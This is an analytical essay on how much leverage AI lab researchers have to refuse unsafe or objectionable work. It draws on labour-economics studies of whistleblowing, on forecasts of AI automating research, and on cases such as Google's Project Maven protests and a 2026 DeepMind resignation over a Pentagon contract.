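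Economists often test for discrimination in hiring by sending employers fictitious applications that differ in one respect. This method would be difficult to use in AI research, where recruiters know candidates through their papers and former colleagues. Many refusals also stay private, so a new employer may never hear of them. A researcher who declines a task quietly and then resigns probably risks her reputation much less than one who explains herself in public.

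### What workers believe they could earn elsewhere

A researcher's decision about whether to refuse depends on what she thinks she would lose, and she could be wrong. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues compared what German workers expected to earn elsewhere with objective benchmarks. Workers whose pay would have changed by 10% if they moved to their outside option expected a change of only 1%. They seem to have assumed that other employers paid roughly what their own did, so people at low-paying firms underestimated what they could earn elsewhere. Respondents who were told what similar workers earned corrected their beliefs and changed their plans for job hunting and pay negotiations.

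At a top AI lab, the same mistake could make researchers too confident about their alternatives. Suppose a researcher earns $1.0 million a year and could get only $600,000 elsewhere, a cut of 40%. If she misjudged this as badly as the German workers did, she would expect a cut of about 4%, to $960,000. She might then hold out against an ultimatum she would have accepted if she had known what she could earn elsewhere. A manager who knew the market better might wrongly expect her to give in.

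AI researchers may judge their options better than German workers in general do. Recruiters approach them often, and because the labs have grown quickly, many have compared offers recently. But the offers that make the news go to star researchers, which could lead ordinary staff to expect too much. Even a researcher who knew the market rate for her work would not know from that what she could get after being dismissed for refusing unsafe work.

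No public survey appears to have asked AI lab staff whether they would refuse unsafe work, or what they think they would lose by refusing. Staff surveys at the labs have asked how much AI speeds up people's work, and even that is hard to measure. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and argued that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that earlier research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

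A survey about refusal would also face these problems, and employees might not trust their employer to keep their answers anonymous. An outside organization would be more likely to get honest replies. It could also ask about events rather than intentions, such as whether respondents had declined a task in the past year and what happened next.

### When AI can do the refused work

However good her alternatives are, a researcher's leverage also depends on her replacement cost, which AI may be lowering.

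METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo now works, used this to estimate how much AI itself contributes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. (If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.)

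These estimates are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why individual researchers must have sped up by far more than the company's overall progress. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

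Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling output with the same computing power then takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies each researcher's labor by about 10, though she stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Anthropic staff informally put it at about 12.

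If AI makes researchers ten times faster, a refusal delays the employer less, but the employer still loses the same amount of research. Suppose a colleague would once have needed 20 days to take over the refused task and now needs two. The delay is 90% shorter, but in those two days she could have done as much other work as she used to do in 20. An employer that mainly worries about a release date therefore has less reason to accommodate the researcher than before, while one that is short of staff has about as much reason as ever. Similarly, if AI speeds up 100 equally good researchers by the same factor, losing one of them still reduces the lab's research labor by 1%.

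Researchers' refusals would carry less weight once AI can do the research without people. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define it roughly as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. Such a company might still want some human researchers, but it could carry on if they all walked out, so even a collective refusal would lose much of its force.

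The forecast could be wrong by a year or more. The group's simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while its main model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at under 4%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was less surprised, and pointed out that about six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Forecasters have recently underestimated automation, which is a reason to take the 2027 date seriously.

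### Whose judgment labs still need

The main counterargument is that automation makes the remaining human work more valuable. When AI can write the code and run the experiments, progress depends more on choosing the right experiments and noticing misleading results. If only a few dozen people at a lab do this well, each would be harder to replace. Axios reported that labs were placing extraordinary value on a tiny number of such people even as they raced to automate research.

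This helps some researchers much more than others. Forecasters call skill at choosing experiments *research taste*. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to match METR's estimate, its median result was that AI had reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If so, AI can already substitute for an ordinary researcher's judgment, but not for that of a lab's best people. SignalFire describes a similar pattern in software engineering, where junior staff can slow a team down because reviewing code now takes longer than writing it. AI may therefore be reducing the leverage of employees who already have the weakest alternatives, while increasing that of people like Shazeer.

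For now, labs act as though they still need ordinary staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and it would hardly spend $107,000 a month on each of them if software could do their jobs. But many of them work in sales, finance and other departments, so the total does not show how much the company needs any particular researcher.

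Faster progress also means that a delay puts a lab further behind its rivals. If the field moves twice as fast, a three-week delay to a release sets a lab back as much as a six-week delay once did. A refusal can still cause such a delay when the task needs a particular person. If a lab's own rules require its head of safety to approve a release, an AI model can't approve it in her place, and dismissing her for refusing would alarm regulators and colleagues.

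Most researchers don't have that kind of authority, and their leverage will probably shrink as AI improves. So they have a reason to bargain soon, while their leaving would still hurt the lab, for lasting protections such as a written right to decline certain projects.

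## Studies of whether workers speak up more when losing a job costs less

Several research teams have used regulators' counts of worker complaints to test whether people speak up more when dismissal would hurt them less. No economist appears to have made a similar count of how often workers refuse tasks on grounds of conscience. Much of the research on complaints uses those made to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Employee whistleblowing triggers more than half of OSHA's inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

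A worker deciding whether to call OSHA faces nearly the same choice as a researcher deciding whether to object. The refusal model also applies to the worker if *m* is what she would give up to have the danger fixed.

### Unemployment benefits and safety complaints

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied what happened when American states sharply raised unemployment benefits. States set their own benefits and raise them at different times, so the increases work as a natural experiment. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly without changing the job or its hazards.

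Suppose a warehouse worker earns $800 a week and would need 20 weeks to find another job. She thinks there is a 30% chance that reporting a broken safety guard would get her fired. With unemployment benefits of $300 a week, being fired would cost her $10,000, so the expected cost of reporting is $3,000. If the state raises benefits to $400 a week, being fired would cost her $8,000 and the expected cost of reporting falls to $2,400. If having the guard fixed is worth $2,700 to her, the increase leads her to report it when she would otherwise have kept quiet.

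Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more safety complaints about individual facilities after large increases in unemployment benefits. Violations and penalties also rose, so the additional complaints seem to have included real hazards that workers had known about but not reported.

The effects were concentrated at firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, which Heese and Pérez-Cavazos treated as signs that retaliation was more likely. The refusal model predicts this pattern. If the warehouse worker thought she had only a 5% chance of being dismissed, the higher benefit would reduce the expected cost of reporting by $100 rather than $600 and would rarely change her mind.

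Higher benefits could also increase complaints by leading to more layoffs, however. Columbia Business School's *Could a more robust social safety net prove a boon to business?* describes research by Daniel Keum and Stephan Meier, who found that managers were more willing to lay people off in downturns when benefits were higher. Someone who has already lost a job risks much less by complaining about it, so extra layoffs could produce extra complaints even if nobody still employed felt any safer.

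Flammer and Luo (2014), in *Corporate Social Responsibility as a Remedy for Moral Hazard?*, assumed that the same kind of benefit increase makes employees more inclined to misbehave, and studied whether corporate social responsibility counteracts this. If that assumption is right, some workers may become careless when benefits rise, which would make workplaces more dangerous and lead to more complaints and violations. The concentration at poorly monitored firms is consistent with both explanations, because those are also the firms where slacking is easiest. Fear of retaliation still seems the more natural explanation, since it accounts for the complaints directly.

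### Harassment charges after a benefit cut

*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) largely avoids the problem of careless workers, because a victim's own carelessness would not explain why someone harassed her. Dahl and Knepper note that at least 1 in 28 American workers a year say in anonymous surveys that someone sexually harassed them at work, but only 1 in 11,000 file a formal charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law.

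Nobody can count the charges that workers never filed, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the quality of those they did file. If fear first deters workers with weaker or less serious cases, the remaining charges will be stronger on average. Suppose 100 workers would file charges, 25 of which have merit. If 20 of the other 75 workers do not file, the share with merit rises from 25% to 31%. Dahl and Knepper counted a charge as having merit if the employer settled, the worker withdrew it after receiving some benefit, or the EEOC found reasonable cause.

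In July 2013 North Carolina cut its maximum unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. The most a person could collect from the state fell from about $14,000 to $7,000, and the cuts also made residents ineligible for up to 47 weeks of federal benefits. The state made the cuts because its benefit fund was close to insolvency, not because of how employers or harassers were behaving. The share of harassment charges with merit then rose by 7 percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to other states.

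Ordinary changes in the job market had much weaker effects. The online appendix to the published article, *Why is Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, covers about 195,000 charges from 1995 to 2016. When a county's unemployment rose by one percentage point, the share of charges with merit increased by only about 0.3%, from 25.5% to just under 25.6%. Using the unemployment rate instead of the number of unemployed people gave an increase of 1.6%. The 2022 draft, which compared industries within each state, put the increase at 0.5% to 0.7%. A worker who thinks she could find another job may worry less about a general slump than about a cut of thousands of dollars in what she would live on while unemployed.

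The share with merit could also have risen because employers who know that their staff are afraid to report may tolerate worse harassment. The charges would then be more serious even if people's willingness to file had not changed any further. Dahl and Knepper acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also point out that firing a victim costs an employer less when many unemployed people could replace her. A worker also loses more by leaving her job in such a market.

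The charges also show why a legal claim is a poor substitute for having another good job available. More than 63% of the charges alleged retaliation, and about 70% of those retaliation charges involved firing. The average payout was about $6,000 whether or not the worker alleged retaliation, and 95% of expected payouts were below $24,000.

### Fear of deportation

Grittner and Johnson (2021), in *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, studied workers who could be deported if they came to the attention of an employer or official. Under a program called Secure Communities, local police shared the fingerprints of people they arrested with federal immigration authorities. Counties joined at different times, so Grittner and Johnson could compare workplaces before and after their county joined.

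Complaints to safety regulators fell substantially at workplaces with Hispanic workers. Injuries there rose, so the drop in complaints did not mean that those workplaces had become safer. Grittner and Johnson concluded that employers had probably invested less in safety once their workers became less willing to complain. In a 2020 draft, they also reported that more dangerous workplaces generally produce more complaints, but that the pattern reverses where a larger share of the workers are Hispanic. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore tend to overlook some of the workers in most danger.

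Unlike an AI researcher on an H-1B, many of the workers whom Secure Communities frightened had no legal status, or had relatives without it, and could face deportation while still employed. A sponsored researcher is in the country lawfully and is at risk only if she loses her job. The federal proposal to end the 60-day grace period would narrow this difference. The injuries also suggest that silence does more than leave a hazard unreported. A lab that expects its visa holders to keep quiet may take less care to prevent hazards.

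*Immigration enforcement undermines worker health and safety* (2025), an account of the study, recommends more unions as the remedy. A union can file a complaint on its members' behalf, so no single worker has to come forward.

Stronger protection against dismissal seems to have the opposite effect from immigration enforcement. Dahl and Knepper cite research by Matthew Johnson and others, which found that serious injuries fell by 12% in states that protected whistleblowers from retaliation in the 1970s and 1980s, when *Tameny* and *Pierce* were decided.

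### Publicity and reassurance

Reporting also depends on whether workers think it will achieve anything. Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programs or doubt that regulators will investigate their tips. Regulators, including OSHA, try to change this by issuing press releases about their enforcement actions. Workers can learn from a press release that they can report and that the agency may act, but it doesn't reduce what they would lose by being fired. For a researcher considering a refusal, the nearest equivalent is probably hearing that a colleague refused and that the company changed its plans.

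The American Accounting Association described an experiment in which an employer's explicit promises not to retaliate against whistleblowers made people less likely to report wrongdoing. One possible reason is that such a promise reminds people that retaliation could happen, much as a reminder about a noncompete kept recruiters from working for a rival. If so, Google's statement that it doesn't enforce its lifetime ban on criticism may have reassured some DeepMind staff less than the company hoped.

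### Stock options and silence

Companies can also give employees more to lose by speaking up. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examined companies accused of publishing false accounts. While they were misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees more stock options than comparable companies did, and more than they granted at other times. Among these companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

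*Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) describes a study of 663 firms that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. These firms issued 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting than companies that had not been accused, and their rate of issuing options fell by 32% once the misreporting stopped. Firms with no whistleblower had granted 78% more options than firms that a whistleblower exposed.

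Options give an employee a stronger reason to stay silent than ordinary shares do. Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and news of false accounts would push them down to $80. A shareholder would lose 20% of the value of her shares, but an employee with new options to buy at $80 would lose her entire gain of $20 per share. An early employee with options to buy at $5 would lose $20 of a $95 gain, or 21%, which is close to the shareholder's loss. The newest options therefore give employees the strongest reason to stay silent, and a company that is misreporting can grant more of them at any time.

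The statistics fall well short of proving that companies do this on purpose or that it works. In a *Discussion* of the paper, Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and said further research had to rule out other explanations. One possibility is rapid growth, since a fast-growing company may hire many people and pay them in options, and may also be tempted to exaggerate its profits when growth slows. Its option grants would then rise and fall with the misreporting even if nobody at the company had thought about whistleblowers.

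Morris also notes that whistleblowers targeted only about 10% of the companies. The comparison between those companies and the rest depends on fewer than 70 cases. All the companies in the data had been caught, as Call and colleagues emphasized, so firms that kept everyone quiet are missing. If those firms had granted the most stock options, the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

Equity can also give employees a reason to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that long-term shareholder value depends partly on stopping fraud before it gets out of control, so people who hold stock for years should want someone to expose it early. Research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) suggests that when ordinary employees receive substantial equity grants, those who monitor the company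 pay closer attention to the quality of its accounts.

At an AI lab, a researcher's shares give her a reason to object if she thinks a rushed model could cause a disaster that ruins the company, but a reason to keep quiet if she thinks the harm would fall on strangers and never be traced to the lab. Refusing a task in private is less likely to affect the share price than exposing a fraud. Unless her refusal delays something investors are waiting for, the main danger to her equity is being fired before it vests.

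### Limits on gag clauses

After the #MeToo movement drew attention to agreements that hid sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois restricted employers' use of contracts to conceal unlawful conduct at work. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) tested whether workers then spoke up more in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*. They counted both confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses as nondisclosure agreements because employers often combine them.

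The laws differed in strength. California's took effect in January 2019, covered all unlawful acts in the workplace and applied to existing contracts. New Jersey's took effect in March 2019 and covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Illinois's took effect in January 2020 and applied to new contracts that employers imposed as a condition of the job.

Sockin and colleagues used about 3.65 million reviews by current and former employees on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers from one to five stars. They didn't know which reviewers had signed a nondisclosure agreement, but they knew how common the agreements were in each industry, from 41% of workers in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. If the agreements had been suppressing criticism, ratings should have fallen most in the industries that used them most, and only in the three states.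 Comparing industries within a state removes the effect of other harassment laws that applied to every industry there.

Ratings fell in this way. The drop would be 0.27 stars larger in an industry where everybody had signed such an agreement than in one where nobody had. About 60% of workers were covered on average, so the typical drop was 0.16 stars, almost 5% of the average rating of 3.5. Reviewers also wrote longer descriptions of their employers' faults but not of their good points.

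The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports similar figures from the version published in 2026. Ratings fell by about 6%, mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers offered 6% more advice to management. Ratings fell mostly at employers that already had low ratings.

Workplaces might have become worse at the same time, but the new laws should have discouraged misconduct. Reviewers also became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid. Glassdoor changed its review form around the time California's law took effect, which reduced concealment everywhere, but the change looked similar in industries and states that the laws affected more and in those they affected less. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and concealment to media coverage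 of nondisclosure agreements.

The 2022 paper also found signs that workers filed more complaints with the EEOC and OSHA after the laws changed, which is much riskier than posting an anonymous review. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that press coverage of the affected companies increased, especially on legal issues and social responsibility, and became more negative. The increase was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility, and the best-known AI labs are highly visible in the media.

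Employers seem to have responded by improving conditions. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, reports that workplaces became safer and companies filled vacancies faster after states limited non-disclosure agreements. Under Secure Communities, workers complained less and got hurt more. The opposite happened here, which makes it more believable that employers adjust their behavior to how freely their staff can speak.

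The laws covered only speech about unlawful conduct, so they would not have protected Sofia Liguori's criticism of Google's military contracts. They reduced the risk of a lawsuit but did not reduce the cost of losing a job.

### What happens to people who speak up

The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies on the American government's behalf for defrauding it, and keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used court documents to identify about 1,600 employees who had sued, and public records to track as many as 1,168 of them.

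Most of the whistleblowers said in their lawsuits that the company had ignored the problem when they raised it. Only 6% of companies opened an internal investigation, while 10% tried to cover the problem up. Employers fired more than a third of the whistleblowers, harassed about 16%, threatened about 10% and demoted about 6%. In 21% of cases, they did not retaliate. These figures come only from the people suing, who have reason to describe retaliation fully.

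Many recovered. Dey and colleagues found career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find a new job:

| | Next job | Latest job, about eight years after suing |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the old job, or equivalent | 52% | 58% |
| Self-employed | 21% | 16% |
| In a different industry | 35% | 42% |
| In a different state | 16% | 24% |

People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile on a networking site, so this group probably did better than average. For the larger sample, Dey and colleagues compared each whistleblower with people of the same gender and similar age in similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after suing, the whistleblowers' income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower than their peers', a gap of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They were more likely to face court judgments and liens in the short term, but not bankruptcy or divorce.

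The true fall in earnings could be considerably larger than 8.6%, because the background checks recorded the median income of each person's neighborhood rather than the person's own pay. A whistleblower who lost half her salary but stayed in her house would show no loss.

An expected reward of about $140,000 would more than cover a loss of $6,500 a year for two decades. But whistleblowers receive a reward only if their case recovers money from the company. Otherwise, they bear the whole loss. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, a summary of their work, Dey and colleagues report that rank-and-file employees suffered most of the financial harm, while middle and senior managers suffered little. AI researchers may be more like the managers, since they too have savings and valuable reputations.

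Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees revealed 19% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Dey and colleagues report that the later version of the study covered 17 employee whistleblowers, of whom 82% were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Dyck and colleagues reached the gloomier conclusion that employees "seem to lose outright from whistleblowing".

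The two studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Dyck and colleagues looked at what happened to the whistleblower's job, while Dey and colleagues also looked at her circumstances years later. A researcher who lost her job at one lab but was doing well at another within a year could count as harmed in the first study and recovered in the second. But the short-term figures differ too. Only around two fifths of those who sued under the False Claims Act were fired or demoted. The frauds in the earlier study were public scandals at large companies, where an employee who spoke out might become well known. False Claims Act suits stay secret while the government investigates, and many of the defendants are smaller. The 82% in the earlier study is also imprecise because it represents 14 of only 17 people.

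The larger study is the better guide to long-term effects. Both studies give reason to expect trouble in the first few months, which is the period a researcher facing an ultimatum has to plan for.

Neither study can show what would have happened to people who stayed silent. In the example of the three researchers, only A still refuses when given an ultimatum, and leaving costs her $0.5 million. A study of those who refused would therefore report an average loss of $0.5 million, although the average exit cost for all three is just over $1.0 million. People who expect to lose the most are the least likely to appear in the data, so the observed losses probably understate the losses that deter everyone else. The data may also be biased in the opposite direction, because a person whom the company has already fired has less to lose by suing, and some of her later difficulties might have come from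 a career that was going badly anyway.

Both teams found that money affects who comes forward. When appeals court rulings increased what whistleblowers could gain, district courts bound by those rulings received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the new cases for longer and the parties settled more of them, so the extra suits do not seem frivolous. People also did not become less likely to raise the problem inside the company first. Dyck and colleagues likewise found that rewards helped uncover frauds against the government without producing more frivolous suits.

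Collier's *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* summarizes an argument by the researcher Zheng that very large rewards reduce whistleblowing, because companies respond by telling their employees less. A lab could also respond to frequent refusals by telling its researchers less. For example, it could divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces, so that the people working on each piece would see nothing to object to.

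### From complaints to refusals at an AI lab

A manager always knows who refused a task, but some complaints are confidential. OSHA withholds a worker's name if she asks, although the EEOC notifies the employer of a charge within 10 days. Reducing what a worker would lose by being dismissed should therefore affect refusals more than confidential complaints. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of dismissal if she complains confidentially and a 50% chance if she refuses. If dismissal would cost her $200,000 less, the expected cost of complaining falls by $20,000 and the expected cost of refusing falls by $100,000. If her manager tells her to do the work or be fired, refusing means certain dismissal, so its expected cost falls by the full $200,000.

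A complaint can bring in an inspector with the power to impose penalties, while a lone refusal usually just takes one person off a project. Most workers in these studies were also alleging that their employer had broken a law. A researcher who objects to lawful work may have no agency to complain to, and if she doubts that objecting will change anything, making it less risky will do less to persuade her to object.

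Unemployment benefits are also small compared with what AI researchers can earn. Before North Carolina cut its benefits, an unemployed person could collect at most about $14,000 from the state. A researcher earning $50,000 a month makes that in less than nine days, so no plausible change in unemployment benefits would affect her decision. She might not even qualify for them, because states generally deny benefits to people fired for misconduct, and an employer could argue that refusing a lawful instruction was misconduct.

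Changes in equity terms can be much larger, relative to pay, than changes in benefits. The warehouse worker's higher benefit was worth two and a half weeks of her wages. When OpenAI abolished its vesting cliff, a researcher ten months into the $2.4 million grant in the earlier example could leave with ten months' worth of shares that she would previously have lost. If highly paid people respond to such changes even half as strongly, in proportion to their pay, as the workers in these studies did, the changes could substantially affect refusals. But they may respond less, because someone with millions in savings can act on her conscience whatever the terms of her latest grant.

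Anthropic's stock market listing offers a way to test whether workers speak up more when they can better afford to lose their jobs, because each stage of its lock-up release lets staff sell more of their vested shares. SB 53 requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. If Anthropic let an outside researcher count those reports before and after each stage, and asked the people reporting only whether they held many vested shares, the researcher could see whether reports rose more among those who had just become able to sell.

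## Case reports: refusals, resignations and dismissals at AI labs

Nobody appears to have counted refusals at AI labs, so the most direct evidence comes from individual cases that journalists or the people involved have described. Few of these cases involve someone refusing a task. In most, people argued against a contract, resigned, or lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders. The clearest refusal by people who apparently kept their jobs happened at Google in 2018.

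### The engineers who would not build an air gap

In early 2018, a group of influential software engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, which keeps one customer's data on hardware physically separate from everyone else's. National security agencies especially want this feature from a cloud provider. The engineers did not think their employer should help the government wage war, according to Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), which drew on four current and former employees. Admiring colleagues called the engineers the Group of Nine.

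One person recalled that Urs Hölzle, then Google's top technical executive, heard employees' objections to a feature and said the company would postpone it. Another said the employees had reduced the feature's scope. Google might still have built it later with other staff.

The feature was not technically difficult, and Bloomberg News thought Google could easily find other engineers to do the work. An employer in that position would normally reassign the objectors and continue. Google postponed the feature instead, which suggests it was worried about more than losing nine people's labor. It may have feared that the objection would spread. The objection did spread, and the employees who spoke to Bloomberg News described the refusal as a catalyst for the much larger protest that followed.

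The nine's potential losses and job prospects at the time are not public. Amazon and Microsoft, the obvious alternatives for cloud engineers, already sold government agencies the kind of service the nine were refusing to build. But the nine had some reason to think that objecting was safe. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, several Google engineers had confronted Hölzle about the company's alleged role and threatened to resign. A former executive who attended the meeting said that Hölzle supported them.

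### Project Maven

The larger protest concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analyzed drone footage. Most staff outside the cloud division learned of it in February 2018, five months after Google signed. More than 4,000 people, about 5% of full-time staff, signed a petition against it. Some resigned, including Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who had joined in 2011.

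In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. In October it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked government certifications that parts of the work required. The air gap would have helped it qualify for sensitive contracts like this one, so the nine may have contributed to this decision too.

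Most of the Maven protesters were objecting to other people's work, and signing a petition alongside thousands of colleagues carried little risk. Giving way also cost Google little. The head of its cloud division told staff the contract was worth $9 million. Later reports said Google expected $15 million, growing to as much as $250 million. Even $250 million would have been about 0.2% of its parent company's revenue that year.

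The policy did not last. By 2021 Google wanted a share of the Pentagon contract that replaced JEDI. The director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit thought the protesters had "caught [Google's managers] flat-footed" in 2018 and suggested that the company was better prepared this time (Fortune, 2021). In 2024 Time reported on a letter circulated inside DeepMind arguing that any involvement with the military conflicted with the company's principles. The same year Google dismissed about 50 employees, by the organizers' count, after sit-ins over its cloud contract with Israel. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles.

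### Alex Turner and the Pentagon deal

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to keep Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms, though he did not refuse a task. In his July 15, 2026 essay, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he explains that he ruled out strikes and mass resignations because he thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He thought it might care if a few people it could hardly replace were ready to leave, and that one might be enough. He settled on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had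 signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

Turner tried to make it easier for Dean to act. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop such a deal, and several senior employees signaled that they would take a stand if Dean did. Turner also used vacation days to draft 25 pages of rules, so that Dean would have something specific to demand. The rules would have required human control over each use of force, barred the use of AI to profile people not already under investigation, and set up an internal review body. Dean had lunch with Turner in March but did not take up Turner's suggestion that Dean lead the review body.

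Turner next sent the rules to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate them. Turner says they never did. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not accept the Pentagon's terms.

On April 27, Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Hours earlier, more than 600 Google employees had publicly asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject classified military work. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no veto over lawful operations. Turner considers these limits unenforceable.

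He left after finding he could no longer work. What he forfeited is not public. OpenAI's safety team contacted him, so he had at least one possible alternative, but he declined to talk to them and was unemployed when he wrote the essay. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon, so a job there was unlikely to suit someone with his objection.

His campaign did have one visible effect. He had persuaded Dean and several colleagues to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, and The New York Times reported that the Google signatures made some officials more worried that the company might back out of a deal. Those officials already remembered the 2018 refusal, so a refusal can affect an employer's negotiations years later, even after the employer has changed its policy.

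Turner infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign. This is a guess, since Turner did not know what Dean and Pichai said to each other, and a threat might have failed. Fortune (2026) explains why staff had less power than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so Google could say it was doing nothing unusual. It could also argue that holding out would expose it to serious legal and business risks. Giving way to staff in 2018 had lost Google one small contract, but doing so in 2026 might have brought the treatment Anthropic received. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

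Turner relied on one person because he thought that if several senior people threatened to leave together, Google could offer some of them a $15 million retention bonus. Once a few accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. This fits the earlier point that an employer can deal with refusers one at a time. But a plan that relies on one person fails completely if that person declines.

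The 2018 pledge also proved a weak commitment. Dean, Hassabis and other senior signers were still at Google when Turner published his essay, though Dean left the next month to found his start-up. Turner argues that because they stayed after the deal, everyone who negotiates with them will learn to trust their next promise less. A signer could reply that selling a general-purpose model to an army is different from helping to build autonomous weapons, particularly when the contract discourages that use. That reply would have been harder to make if signers had pledged to refuse a specific act, such as working for a company that sells models without binding limits.

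### Resigning over other people's work

Unlike the nine engineers, most DeepMind staff in 2026 had no specific task to refuse. The Pentagon was buying access to models that Google also sells to everyone else, so an employee who improved them for ordinary customers also improved them for the military, and transferring to another team that worked on the models would not change this. The contract does require Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. An engineer assigned that work could refuse it much as the nine did, but no such refusal is public.

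Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, criticized the deal while still employed, telling Business Insider he was "incredibly ashamed", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Business Today (2026) reported in June that he had given a similar reason for leaving, but Turner's July essay describes him as a current employee. If Turner is right, Kirsch kept his job for at least two and a half months after criticizing the deal under his own name.

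René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security at Google, resigned. He said he was a pacifist who would not work for armed forces engaged in offensive warfare, and that nobody inside the company was debating the deal. Business Today reported that he would serve his notice until August 31 and then work on privacy, encryption and digital identity. He could do that work in many places because it does not require a frontier lab's computers. How much he gave up in pay and shares is not public.

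Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that by August multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, had resigned in March over OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and that the company would keep discussing the issue with employees, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

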